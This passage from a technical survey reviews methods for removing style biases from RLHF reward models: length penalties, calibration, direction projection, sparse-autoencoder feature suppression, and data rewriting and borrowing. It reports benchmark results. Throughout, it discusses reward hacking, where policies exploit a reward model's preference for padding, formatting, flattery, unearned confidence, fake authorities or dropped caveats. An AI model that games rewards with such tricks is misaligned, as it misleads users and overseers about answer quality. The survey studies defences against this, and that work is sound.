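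The working version, called CARD, covers the case with a known label. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and rebuilds the text from them, and penalizes dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. A small reward network then learns from $Z_C$ alone. On artificial data with known factors, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

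The text tests varied how far a planted cue could mislead the reward model and recorded the lowest accuracy. With "Yes, you are right." as the cue, CARD's worst result was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward network on BERT features. With shoe reviews in which colour went with praise and size with complaints, CARD's worst result was 60% and the ordinary network's was 31%. Random scoring got 49% in both tests, so CARD avoided being misled but was not very accurate.

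In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward network that used all of the autoencoder's factors, including the unwanted ones, reached 55%, so most of the rise from 31% came from the autoencoder. Discarding the unwanted factors added five points and cut a direct measure of reliance on the cue from 0.42 to 0.15.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without any information about the cue. Their CausalRM maps the last hidden state $h$ to a "causal" part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ of 512. Four pressures shape the division:

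- A linear reward head uses only $z^c$ and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.
- A KL term on each part charges the network for the information it stores there.
- A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from both parts together, so that neither can go empty.
- A second head, the adversary, learns to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$. The network reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the earlier layers, which trains them to make $z^{nc}$ useless for that purpose.

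The last of these is an odd way to remove a bias, because it clears the discarded part of anything that predicts the labels, and length bias matters because length predicts the labels. It therefore pushes length towards $z^c$, the part that determines the reward. Only the KL term on $z^c$ works against this, and a cue as simple and useful as length takes little information to store. Yang and colleagues prove that the data determine the causal part under certain conditions. One is that the learned part has the same distribution across environments in which the unwanted factors vary, but the training loss uses no environments.

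CausalRM still outperformed ordinary training on school and competition mathematics. It picked the right solution in 70.1% of pairs from the training distribution and 85.6% from other sources, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for ordinary training. To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped chosen solutions by length and took the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, which was set up to target length. The ordinary reward model here gave long solutions lower rewards, so the correction was for a bias against length instead of the usual bias towards it.

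CausalRM was also more sensitive to content. When the researchers replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, its reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems from the training distribution, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training and 72.5% for the best competing method. Training the reward model took only 5% longer.

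In the test on dialogue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" began 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, it is the chosen one 16 times out of 17. The reward that best fits these labels gives the phrase a bonus of $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ points. On test pairs where the phrase was placed at random, ordinary training reached 59.2% accuracy, ODIN 66.7% and CausalRM 70.6%, 1.7 points below CausalRM's result with clean training data.

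The labels strongly favour the phrase, so fitting them can't explain this resistance. Judging by the ablations, the explanation is probably the KL penalty on stored information. A model with one undivided, compressed representation, which amounts to InfoRM, reached 66.8% accuracy, so compression alone supplied two thirds of the gain. Without the KL terms, the divided model's accuracy dropped to 46.0%, well below that of ordinary training. It remains unclear why compression would remove a short, highly predictive phrase, and it might not remove a cue that is easier for the network to store.

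*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses sparsity for a similar purpose. It allows only a few factors to be active for any one response. A second sparsity constraint, on the factors shared by the whole dataset, is meant to reduce the weight of systematic biases. The paper gives an intuitive argument for this, but sparsity can also favor keeping a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

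### What each method needs to know

These methods differ in what the developer has to supply before training, but none of them needs information about the cue afterward.

| Method | Needed for training | Removed, if training succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| FiMi-RM | Token count of each response | Differences in average reward between lengths |
| Format decoupling | Count of each pattern | Linear correlation between reward and count |
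| DIR | A label for each pair | Whatever in the hidden states reveals the label |
| CARD | A label for each text | Every factor that depends on the label |
| CausalRM | Nothing about the cue | Whatever the limit on stored information excludes |

Counts are exact and need no labeling, but they work only for features that a short program can find. Labels can also cover flattery or tone if someone can mark the examples reliably, but any labeling errors affect what the method removes. CausalRM could in principle catch a cue that nobody has thought of, but the developer can't choose what it discards. If a dataset rewards both accuracy and confident phrasing, nothing in the preference pairs indicates that confident phrasing is the one to drop, a problem that Lamparth and colleagues identified for preference data in general.

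## Removing the style part from a finished reward model

Every decomposition described so far happens during the reward model's training. Many developers use a reward model that someone else has trained, and retraining it for each newly discovered bias is expensive. Correcting the finished model avoids retraining. The simplest corrections change only the score. Others change the last layer, or the activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and output) in earlier layers.

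### Subtracting length from the score

The length penalty needs nothing but the length of the response:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|.$$

A common setting is $\alpha = 0.001$ points per character. A response 600 characters longer than its rival then loses 0.6 more points, which cuts its odds of winning by 45% under the Bradley–Terry model.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows why one value of $\alpha$ cannot suit every case. Reward models use different scales, and a 0.6-point penalty hardly matters when typical margins are ten points. The difference in length between responses also varies. About 80% of pairs sampled from a single language model differ by less than 600 characters, compared with about 40% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval. If a reward model already prefers short answers, a penalty makes its bias worse. Across 33 reward models, the penalty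 lowered the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length only from 0.29 to 0.21.

Huang and colleagues estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and that longer responses are no better on average. The average reward at each length then shows the bias. Their method, post-hoc calibration, has three steps:

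1. Score a large batch of responses and record their lengths. This needs no preference labels.
2. For each response, fit a straight line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. Repeat the fit with less weight on outliers.
3. Subtract the line's value at that length from the response's reward.

Suppose three answers to one prompt have the scores below, and the average reward rises up to 900 characters and then levels off.

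| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 300 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Original reward | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average reward at that length | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| After calibration | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After a penalty of 0.001 per character | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Calibration moves A ahead of B, because B's higher score came from its length. It keeps C in first place, because C's extra 600 characters did not automatically raise its score. The length penalty lowers C's score for those characters anyway and puts C last.

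Calibration lowered the average correlation to 0.02 and raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points. However, the shorter response is correct 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time in its Chat-Hard category, so overcorrecting can also raise the score. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the subtraction, they got the best results by removing 1.4 times the estimated bias, which leaves a preference for short answers.

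They also used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. A language model wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. With Llama 3 8B and a reward model called GRM, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.0% to 50.5% and shortened the average answer from 2,438 to 1,858 characters. The plain penalty reached 48.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on fitting a curve.

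Overshooting is easier to see on RM-Bench, because a reward model with no preference for style should do about equally well on Easy and Hard. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports these accuracies for a smaller GRM and for FsfairX, another open reward model. The last row is the paper's own method, which edits neurons.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%), Easy / Normal / Hard | GRM | FsfairX |
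|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.7 / 71.5 / 45.7 | 88.4 / 75.7 / 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 / 71.6 / 51.3 | 82.4 / 77.1 / 59.6 |
| Calibration | 69.5 / 70.2 / 67.0 | 59.6 / 74.1 / 80.1 |
| Neuron-level intervention | 86.2 / 71.9 / 47.6 | 89.0 / 75.7 / 49.0 |

Calibration made GRM almost neutral but left FsfairX with a strong preference for short, plain answers. One likely reason is that the curve, like ODIN's length loss, pools responses to all prompts, which can leave the wrong relationship between style and reward within each prompt. A calibration strength that works for one reward model therefore needs checking on the next, even though the method fits a new curve for each model.

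DPO has no separate score to correct, so Park and colleagues move the penalty into the training loss. If a policy maximises $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ with the usual KL penalty, the closed form for the best policy becomes

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

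The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving the length term in Park and colleagues' loss. The length term has a plus sign because the loss must fit the raters' original, unpenalised preferences. As with any frozen length expert, training gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one.

The win rate at matched length rose on a summarisation task as well as on HH, and the gain on summarisation was close to 15%. On both tasks, the runs with a length term and a low $\beta$ moved further from the starting model than those with a high $\beta$, so the models had changed in other ways without their outputs becoming longer.

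### Removing a direction from the last layer

You cannot tell padding from useful detail by counting tokens. Fein and colleagues instead look for length bias inside the network. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, assumes that a simple cue corresponds roughly to one direction in the last hidden state $h$.

To find the direction for length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. They averaged the hidden states for each version, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector $p$ is the probe. At scoring time, they remove the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

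$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With the usual linear last layer, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, the projection has exactly the same effect as changing the layer's weights once:

$$w' = w - (w^{\top}p)\,p.$$

Moving a hidden state along $p$ no longer changes the score. If evidence of quality lies partly along $p$, that part stops counting too.

The probe came only from mathematics problems, but it also worked on RewardBench 2, a broader test set. For an older reward model that strongly favoured long answers, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one newer model, which had penalised padded answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy over five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not suffer materially, though their tolerance of five points is generous.

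They then tested best-of-N with 64 candidates per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. The projection did better than post-hoc calibration on both measures. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. These reward models had little length bias within prompts to begin with, which limits how much any correction could help.

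Removing some biases takes more than one direction. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs in which the worse response uses a specific trick, such as citing a fake authority or dropping necessary caveats. The directions come from legal and policy pairs whose two responses have nearly the same length. For each of the three or four tricks that most often led a reward model to prefer the worse response, HARVE averages the difference in hidden states over the pairs where this happened. It then removes the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by these directions.

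Accuracy on the targeted tricks rose by 15 to 36 points across eight reward models, while accuracy on the other tricks changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. RM-Bench Hard accuracy rose for seven of the eight. These gains are harder to interpret because subtracting the component once makes the reward model indifferent to it, while subtracting more turns a bonus into a penalty. HARVE tunes the strength on held-out pairs, and the tuned value was between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model. The response with the trick is always the worse one in those pairs, so the tuning does not discourage a penalty.

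### How BiasReducer chooses and edits a bias

HARVE and the probe both need someone to decide which bias to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits for seven cues in advance and uses the data to choose which to apply. The cues are length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

First, BiasReducer trains a small encoder on about 54,000 preference pairs to measure each cue from the hidden states. The encoder has one output, $z_a$, reserved for each cue $a$. The length output has to track differences in word count between real responses, and also rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when a rewrite shortens it. Most of the other cues have similar measurements and rewrites. An extra output absorbs changes that all rewrites share, to keep the rewriting model's style out of the cue outputs.

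Second, it finds the direction in which the hidden states vary with the cue, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$, and edits the last layer along it:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the edited reward has zero covariance with $z_a$ on the data used to estimate the direction. BiasReducer tries twelve values of $\lambda$ up to 2 and keeps the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points. This rule may remove more than the bias itself. On one dataset, the rule gave $\lambda = 1.5$ for length, enough to reverse the original preference.

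Third, BiasReducer ranks the cues for a new set of responses without using preference labels. It ranks them once by how strongly the original reward varies with each cue, and again by how much each edit would change the rewards. It then adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit alone or up to four edits together. When it combines edits, the two-point budget covers their total effect.

The gain in accuracy depended heavily on the choice of direction. The encoder's paired decoder has its own direction for each cue, but editing along those directions raised accuracy by only about half a point on each of three benchmarks, while single edits along $C_a$ raised it by between 6 and 16 points. The ranking also helped find the best edit. On JudgeBiasBench, a test of superficial biases, the four chosen edits included the best available one in 86% of cases, compared with 57% for four chosen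 at random.

With up to four edits, Liu and colleagues raised average accuracy over five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. Arena-StyleConflict consists of real votes in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always picked the shorter response would score 100% on it, so the 18-point gain is evidence that the edits weakened the preference for long answers, but not that they made the models neutral about length.

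The downstream tests are more informative because an overcorrected reward could make the answers worse. They used one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and two small policies, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. In best-of-N with 256 candidates, the edits reduced the share of needlessly verbose answers from 65% to 59% for Qwen3-4B and from 74% to 62% for Llama 3.2 3B. The selected answers were about 40 words shorter, and their quality ratings hardly changed.

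For policy training, Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Trained with original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Trained with edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
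| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Trained with original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Trained with edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in Qwen's answers and made Llama's shorter than before training, with no visible loss of quality. Each row is based on 100 prompts, so each verbosity figure has a standard error of about five points. The differences of 15 and 16 points between the two reward models are probably real. The differences in sycophancy come from four and eight answers and are much less certain. RM-Mistral-7B was also a favourable choice, because of the five models it had the lowest original accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict and gained the most from editing.

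### Switching off style features in earlier layers

By the last layer, a network has combined the raw signs of formatting with its evaluation of the content. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier in the network, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

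GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then removed the markup without changing the words. SteerRM compares how active each feature is in the two versions. To find features whose activity rises strongly and consistently with Markdown, it ranks them by the average rise divided by the variance of that rise, after rescaling both. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the top ten features to zero and passes the rebuilt hidden states to the next layer.

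SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy and by 1.0 on Normal, where both answers have the same style, so overall accuracy changed by less than half a point. Average accuracy is still 83% on Easy and 54% on Hard, so a large bias remains. RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown, but SteerRM targets only Markdown.

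The same procedure also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the rejected responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the matching features raised it to 66.0%.

Most of the features linked to Markdown were in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders, which were trained on the original Llama model, did not accurately reconstruct the reward models' hidden states in later layers. Those later layers could therefore also contain formatting features.

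*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also finds that neurons correlated with style are mostly in early layers. Its method, CIRM, works on individual neurons and needs no autoencoder. It measures five cues in 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, it finds the neurons whose activations at the last token have the highest and lowest rank correlations with the cue. It then fixes each of those neurons at its median value for every response, so they can no longer carry differences in style.

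CIRM edited about 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. The edits did little damage but also removed little bias. In the RM-Bench table, Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. The paper presents the absence of a trade-off between Easy and Hard as an advantage. But if a reward model scores 89% on Easy and 49% on Hard, a successful correction ought to lower its Easy score, because part of that score comes from style.

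The DPO results fit this reading. When the two reward models were used to choose training pairs for Llama 3 8B, CIRM changed the average answer length by about 1% or less. But it raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. The plain length penalty reached 44.5% and 44.0%, but it lowered the ordinary win rate, while CIRM raised it. So CIRM seems to improve the choice of pairs somewhat, with little effect on length.

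### Entangled features and unfamiliar responses

Removing a direction works badly when the same direction carries useful information. Fein and colleagues found this with sycophancy. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward model then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

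Expressions of confidence are a milder case. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between favouring higher confidence and being able to answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, but a half-strength edit left it unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in both models. The right amount to remove depends on how much real information the cue carries in a given model.

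Sun and colleagues also averaged the difference between hidden states for Markdown and plain text at each layer and subtracted that average from every response. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing, which they attribute to entanglement. This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems. Unlike a projection, the subtraction shifts both responses in a pair by the same amount, whether or not they contain Markdown, so it does not remove the difference between them at that layer. Accuracy may have fallen only because repeated shifts pushed the network into states it never encountered in training. Fein and colleagues' projection lowered accuracy by less than a point.

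The other weakness is that every correction comes from a particular set of responses. Huang and colleagues fit their curve to the same responses they correct, which almost guarantees a near-zero correlation with length on those responses. But a policy in training soon writes different ones. Park and colleagues, for example, found that ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the training data. A curve fitted to the original data has few examples at such lengths. If the curve is flat beyond those examples, any further length bonus remains, and if it keeps rising, the correction may penalise useful detail. Developers could refit the curve as the policy changes, since calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

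Corrections inside the network face the same problem. For their best-of-N test on AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes from AlpacaEval responses, because the source of the examples matters for open-ended prompts. SteerRM's features transferred unevenly between reward models. The ten features found on a Skywork model raised another model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

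BiasReducer chooses new edits for each dataset. Choosing one edit for each part of JudgeBiasBench raised the score by 6.0 points, while applying the edit that looked best on the original preference data to every benchmark raised it by only 1.0. During policy training, Liu and colleagues kept the edited reward model fixed for all 80 rounds. A longer run could lead the policy to responses for which those edits are no longer right.

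## Fixing the preference data instead

A data-side fix changes the preference pairs or their weights and then trains an ordinary reward model, whose scores need no correction. Preparing the data can take very little compute, as when counting tokens, or a lot, as when a strong language model rewrites thousands of answers.

### Balancing, filtering and mismatched answers

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to their preference datasets. Length balancing groups pairs by the difference in length between their responses, then discards some pairs until longer and shorter responses are preferred equally often in each group. Confidence-based truncation trains a first reward model, records its confidence on each pair, uses those values to decide which pairs to drop, and trains again on the rest. Random-negative augmentation adds pairs whose rejected response comes from a different prompt, to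 train the reward model to favor responses that fit the prompt.

Balancing could considerably weaken the link between reward and length, but it lowered accuracy. The random negatives hurt accuracy less but also weakened the link less. None of the three fixes worked on every dataset. Balancing the data also lowered accuracy in Bu and colleagues' baseline on WebGPT.

Balancing needs only a token count, but it discards a third of the dataset if the longer response wins two pairs in three. Balancing also relies on the same assumption as a product of experts with a frozen length expert, which reweights the pairs implicitly. In the earlier example where raters ignore length but better answers tend to be longer, balancing leaves the reward model with the same length penalty of 0.69, because the longer answer deserved to win in most of the discarded pairs. Filtering out pairs that differ in formatting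 carries the same risk if formatting sometimes helps.

### Why balanced averages are not enough

Average response lengths in preference data are a poor predictor of what a reward model will learn. In version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, chosen responses average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. Yet when Li and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on this data, its rewards had a correlation of 0.533 with response length on RM-Bench.

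Arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose the chosen response is 100 tokens longer in three pairs, and the rejected response is 700 tokens longer in a fourth. Chosen responses are then 100 tokens shorter on average, even though the longer response is chosen in three of the four pairs.

Another possible explanation is the makeup of the data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) broke the Skywork data down by source. Almost a third of the pairs come from Magpie Ultra, in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model, with no assistant training, wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers often have headings and numbered steps, while the rejected ones may run on into invented user turns. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to prefer tidy formatting even when the rejected response is long. On RM-Bench, the versions with Markdown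 are also detailed, so a preference for formatting would show up there as a correlation with length.

Wang and colleagues estimated how giving these pairs more weight would change a reward model's loss on RM-Bench. In most categories, the extra weight would help more on Easy, where style favours the right answer, than on Hard. A reward model can therefore learn a cue from a dataset that is balanced only on a related one.

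### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) develops random negatives into a full method that needs no list of cues. In its causal model, a preference label can depend on how well each response answers the prompt and on artifacts, which are features of the responses alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. In ordinary preference data both responses address the prompt, so a network can predict many labels without using the prompt.

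For each prompt, the method borrows the two responses from each of two other prompts. Together with the original two, that makes six responses and 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs, and the label is a tie, meaning a target probability of 50%.

Across the eight-pair groups, every response in the dataset wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. Any feature that depends only on the response therefore appears equally often on the winning and losing sides.

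Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on these pairs removes the artifact's influence, but the balance doesn't guarantee this. A reward model could give a large bonus for addressing the prompt, and a further bonus for length only to answers that address it. It would fit the original pairs as well as before, rank relevant answers above irrelevant ones and score irrelevant ones equally. A policy's answers nearly always address the prompt, so the length bonus would still apply where it does harm. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces such a model.

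Liu and colleagues got encouraging results in tests that started from 700,000 preference pairs and Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Their reward model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is better. They used it to rank samples and to choose pairs for DPO, and measured the results on AlpacaEval.

| | Ordinary reward model | With borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|
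| Best-of-8: length-controlled win rate | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-8: mean characters | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64: length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Best-of-64: mean characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO: length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO: mean characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

In best-of-64, the plain win rate also rose, from 57.6% to 63.0%, even though the selected answers were about 40% shorter. This is good evidence that the selection improved.

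The rise in average accuracy on RewardBench, from 80.6% to 84.2%, is harder to interpret. The largest gain, 14 points, came on Chat-Hard, where a bias towards brevity would also help. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less to gain.

A filtering step may explain much of the effect on length. The full scheme would multiply the dataset by fifteen, so the team scored a random half of the new pairs with the ordinary reward model and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million pairs in total, so the ordinary model must have been that far off on roughly a third of the new pairs it scored. A model with a length bias errs most often when the irrelevant response is the longer one, so the filter tends to keep pairs in which the longer response is rejected.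 In the final data, chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. The ties hardly mattered. Without them, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and its answers were just as long.

The scheme needs no rewriting model, but it needs a first reward model, millions of extra scores and more than three times as much training data. It can also train the reward model to misjudge qualities that do not depend on the prompt, such as safety. An unsafe rejected answer is labelled as better when it is paired with an answer to another prompt, and a safe and an unsafe answer are labelled as tied when both are off topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a separate safety filter. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs still rose by five points in their main experiment, but it did not change with a 2-billion-parameter model.

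### Rewriting rejected answers to carry a bias

Borrowed responses vary every cue at once. To target a single cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training pairs. They looked for Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a given cue, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response while changing as little else as possible. They left the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. They then fine-tuned four already trained reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue, adding 250 examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. This takes far less data than the borrowing scheme, but someone has to specify the cue and pay for the rewrites.

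The table shows the percentage-point changes in how often a reward model prefers the version with the cue (middle column) and how often it disagrees with the majority of human judges (next column).

| Cue | Preference for the cue | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
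| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The reward models' preference for all five cues weakened, but their choices moved clearly closer to people's only for jargon and vagueness. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The estimates for structure and flattery are in the wrong direction. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so there was no excess to remove. In the new pairs, the cue always appears in the rejected response, so increasing the penalty on it keeps lowering the loss, even past neutrality. Adding the same cue to some chosen responses would counteract this. Without such examples, the developer has to measure the bias first and stop training before the model overcorrects.

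Fine-tuning on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as fine-tuning on each one separately. The combined model preferred the longer version in 45.2% of cases, down from 60.1%, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these models, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

### Varying the quality as well

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a short list of attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, covers most of what makes an answer good, while style can vary endlessly. Their method, Crome, uses a strong language model to list these attributes and rewrite answers so that one attribute gets better or worse. The preference data then ranks the original answer above a degraded version and below an improved one.

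A clearer or more complete answer is often longer too, so these pairs alone could strengthen a length bias. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant there, so any remaining difference in score must come from something other than answering the question. For two answers with margin $\Delta$, the tie loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

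which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. (The published total loss gives this term the wrong sign.) The ties have the same loophole as the borrowed responses, because a reward model can ignore length on irrelevant answers and still reward it on relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised model, that the error in recovering the true reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. They assume that each rewrite changes exactly one quality attribute and that quality attributes do not affect spurious features. The second assumption fails when thoroughness, a quality attribute, increases length, a spurious feature.

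In the experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI preference labels. For a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with borrowed responses and 85.5% with Crome. On safety, the scores were 69%, 73% and 84%, in the same order. On Chat-Hard, the category most sensitive to length, Crome scored 65.8% and borrowed responses 69.2%. Crome's advantage thus came from judging content better, and much of that may come from what the rewriting model had already learned about good and safe answers.

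To check this, the team repeated the experiment with a weaker rewriter, the open model Gemma 3 27B. This time the reward model compared two responses directly. Its average accuracy was 85.2% with the rewrites, against 82.5% with borrowed responses and 80.6% with ordinary training. The method evidently doesn't depend on one particular rewriter, but Gemma still has three times as many parameters as the reward model, so it could also be transferring knowledge to it.

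reWordBench, a test that changes the wording or layout of RewardBench examples without changing which answer is better, gives more direct evidence on style. Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still dropped by about 20% relative to the unchanged examples, compared with 21.5% for borrowed responses, so most of the fragility remained. The experiments did not include RM-Bench, which would have shown more plainly how far length and Markdown still swayed the scores.

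### Finding the bias before correcting it

A reward model may favour something that nobody has thought to test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model of 4 to 12 billion parameters to explain a reward model's choices, and then write corrective pairs from what it finds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the explainer two responses and their ranking, and have it propose behaviours that might account for the difference.
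2. Test each proposal with two rewrites. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score.
3. Train the explainer with DPO to prefer proposals that passed both tests over ones that did not.
4. Select behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, add them to rejected responses with GPT-4o, and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs.

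After this training, 38% to 48% of the explainer's proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. The rewrites used to test the proposals can introduce changes other than the intended one.

The team identified six suspect behaviours from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighbouring topics, sounding decisive and giving precise uncertainty figures. Some are far narrower than "length" or "confidence". The reward model may score an answer higher for adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" after an estimate, even when nothing supports the figure. A person or model still has to decide which behaviours count as superficial, and some answers need to state uncertainty.

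Unlike Bharadwaj et al., He et al. included a control fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. RewardHackBench, from the HARVE paper, contains worse answers with tricks that make them look better, and JudgeBench measures general judgement.

| Accuracy (%), before → ordinary pairs → targeted pairs | FsfairX | RM-Mistral-7B | Skywork-V2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, overall | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 |
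| RewardHackBench, style tricks | 74.6 → 79.8 → 78.8 | 72.0 → 75.7 → 75.1 | 80.3 → 79.8 → 79.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 |
| JudgeBench | 58.6 → 59.4 → 60.3 | 63.5 → 61.6 → 62.2 | 70.7 → 71.5 → 70.3 |

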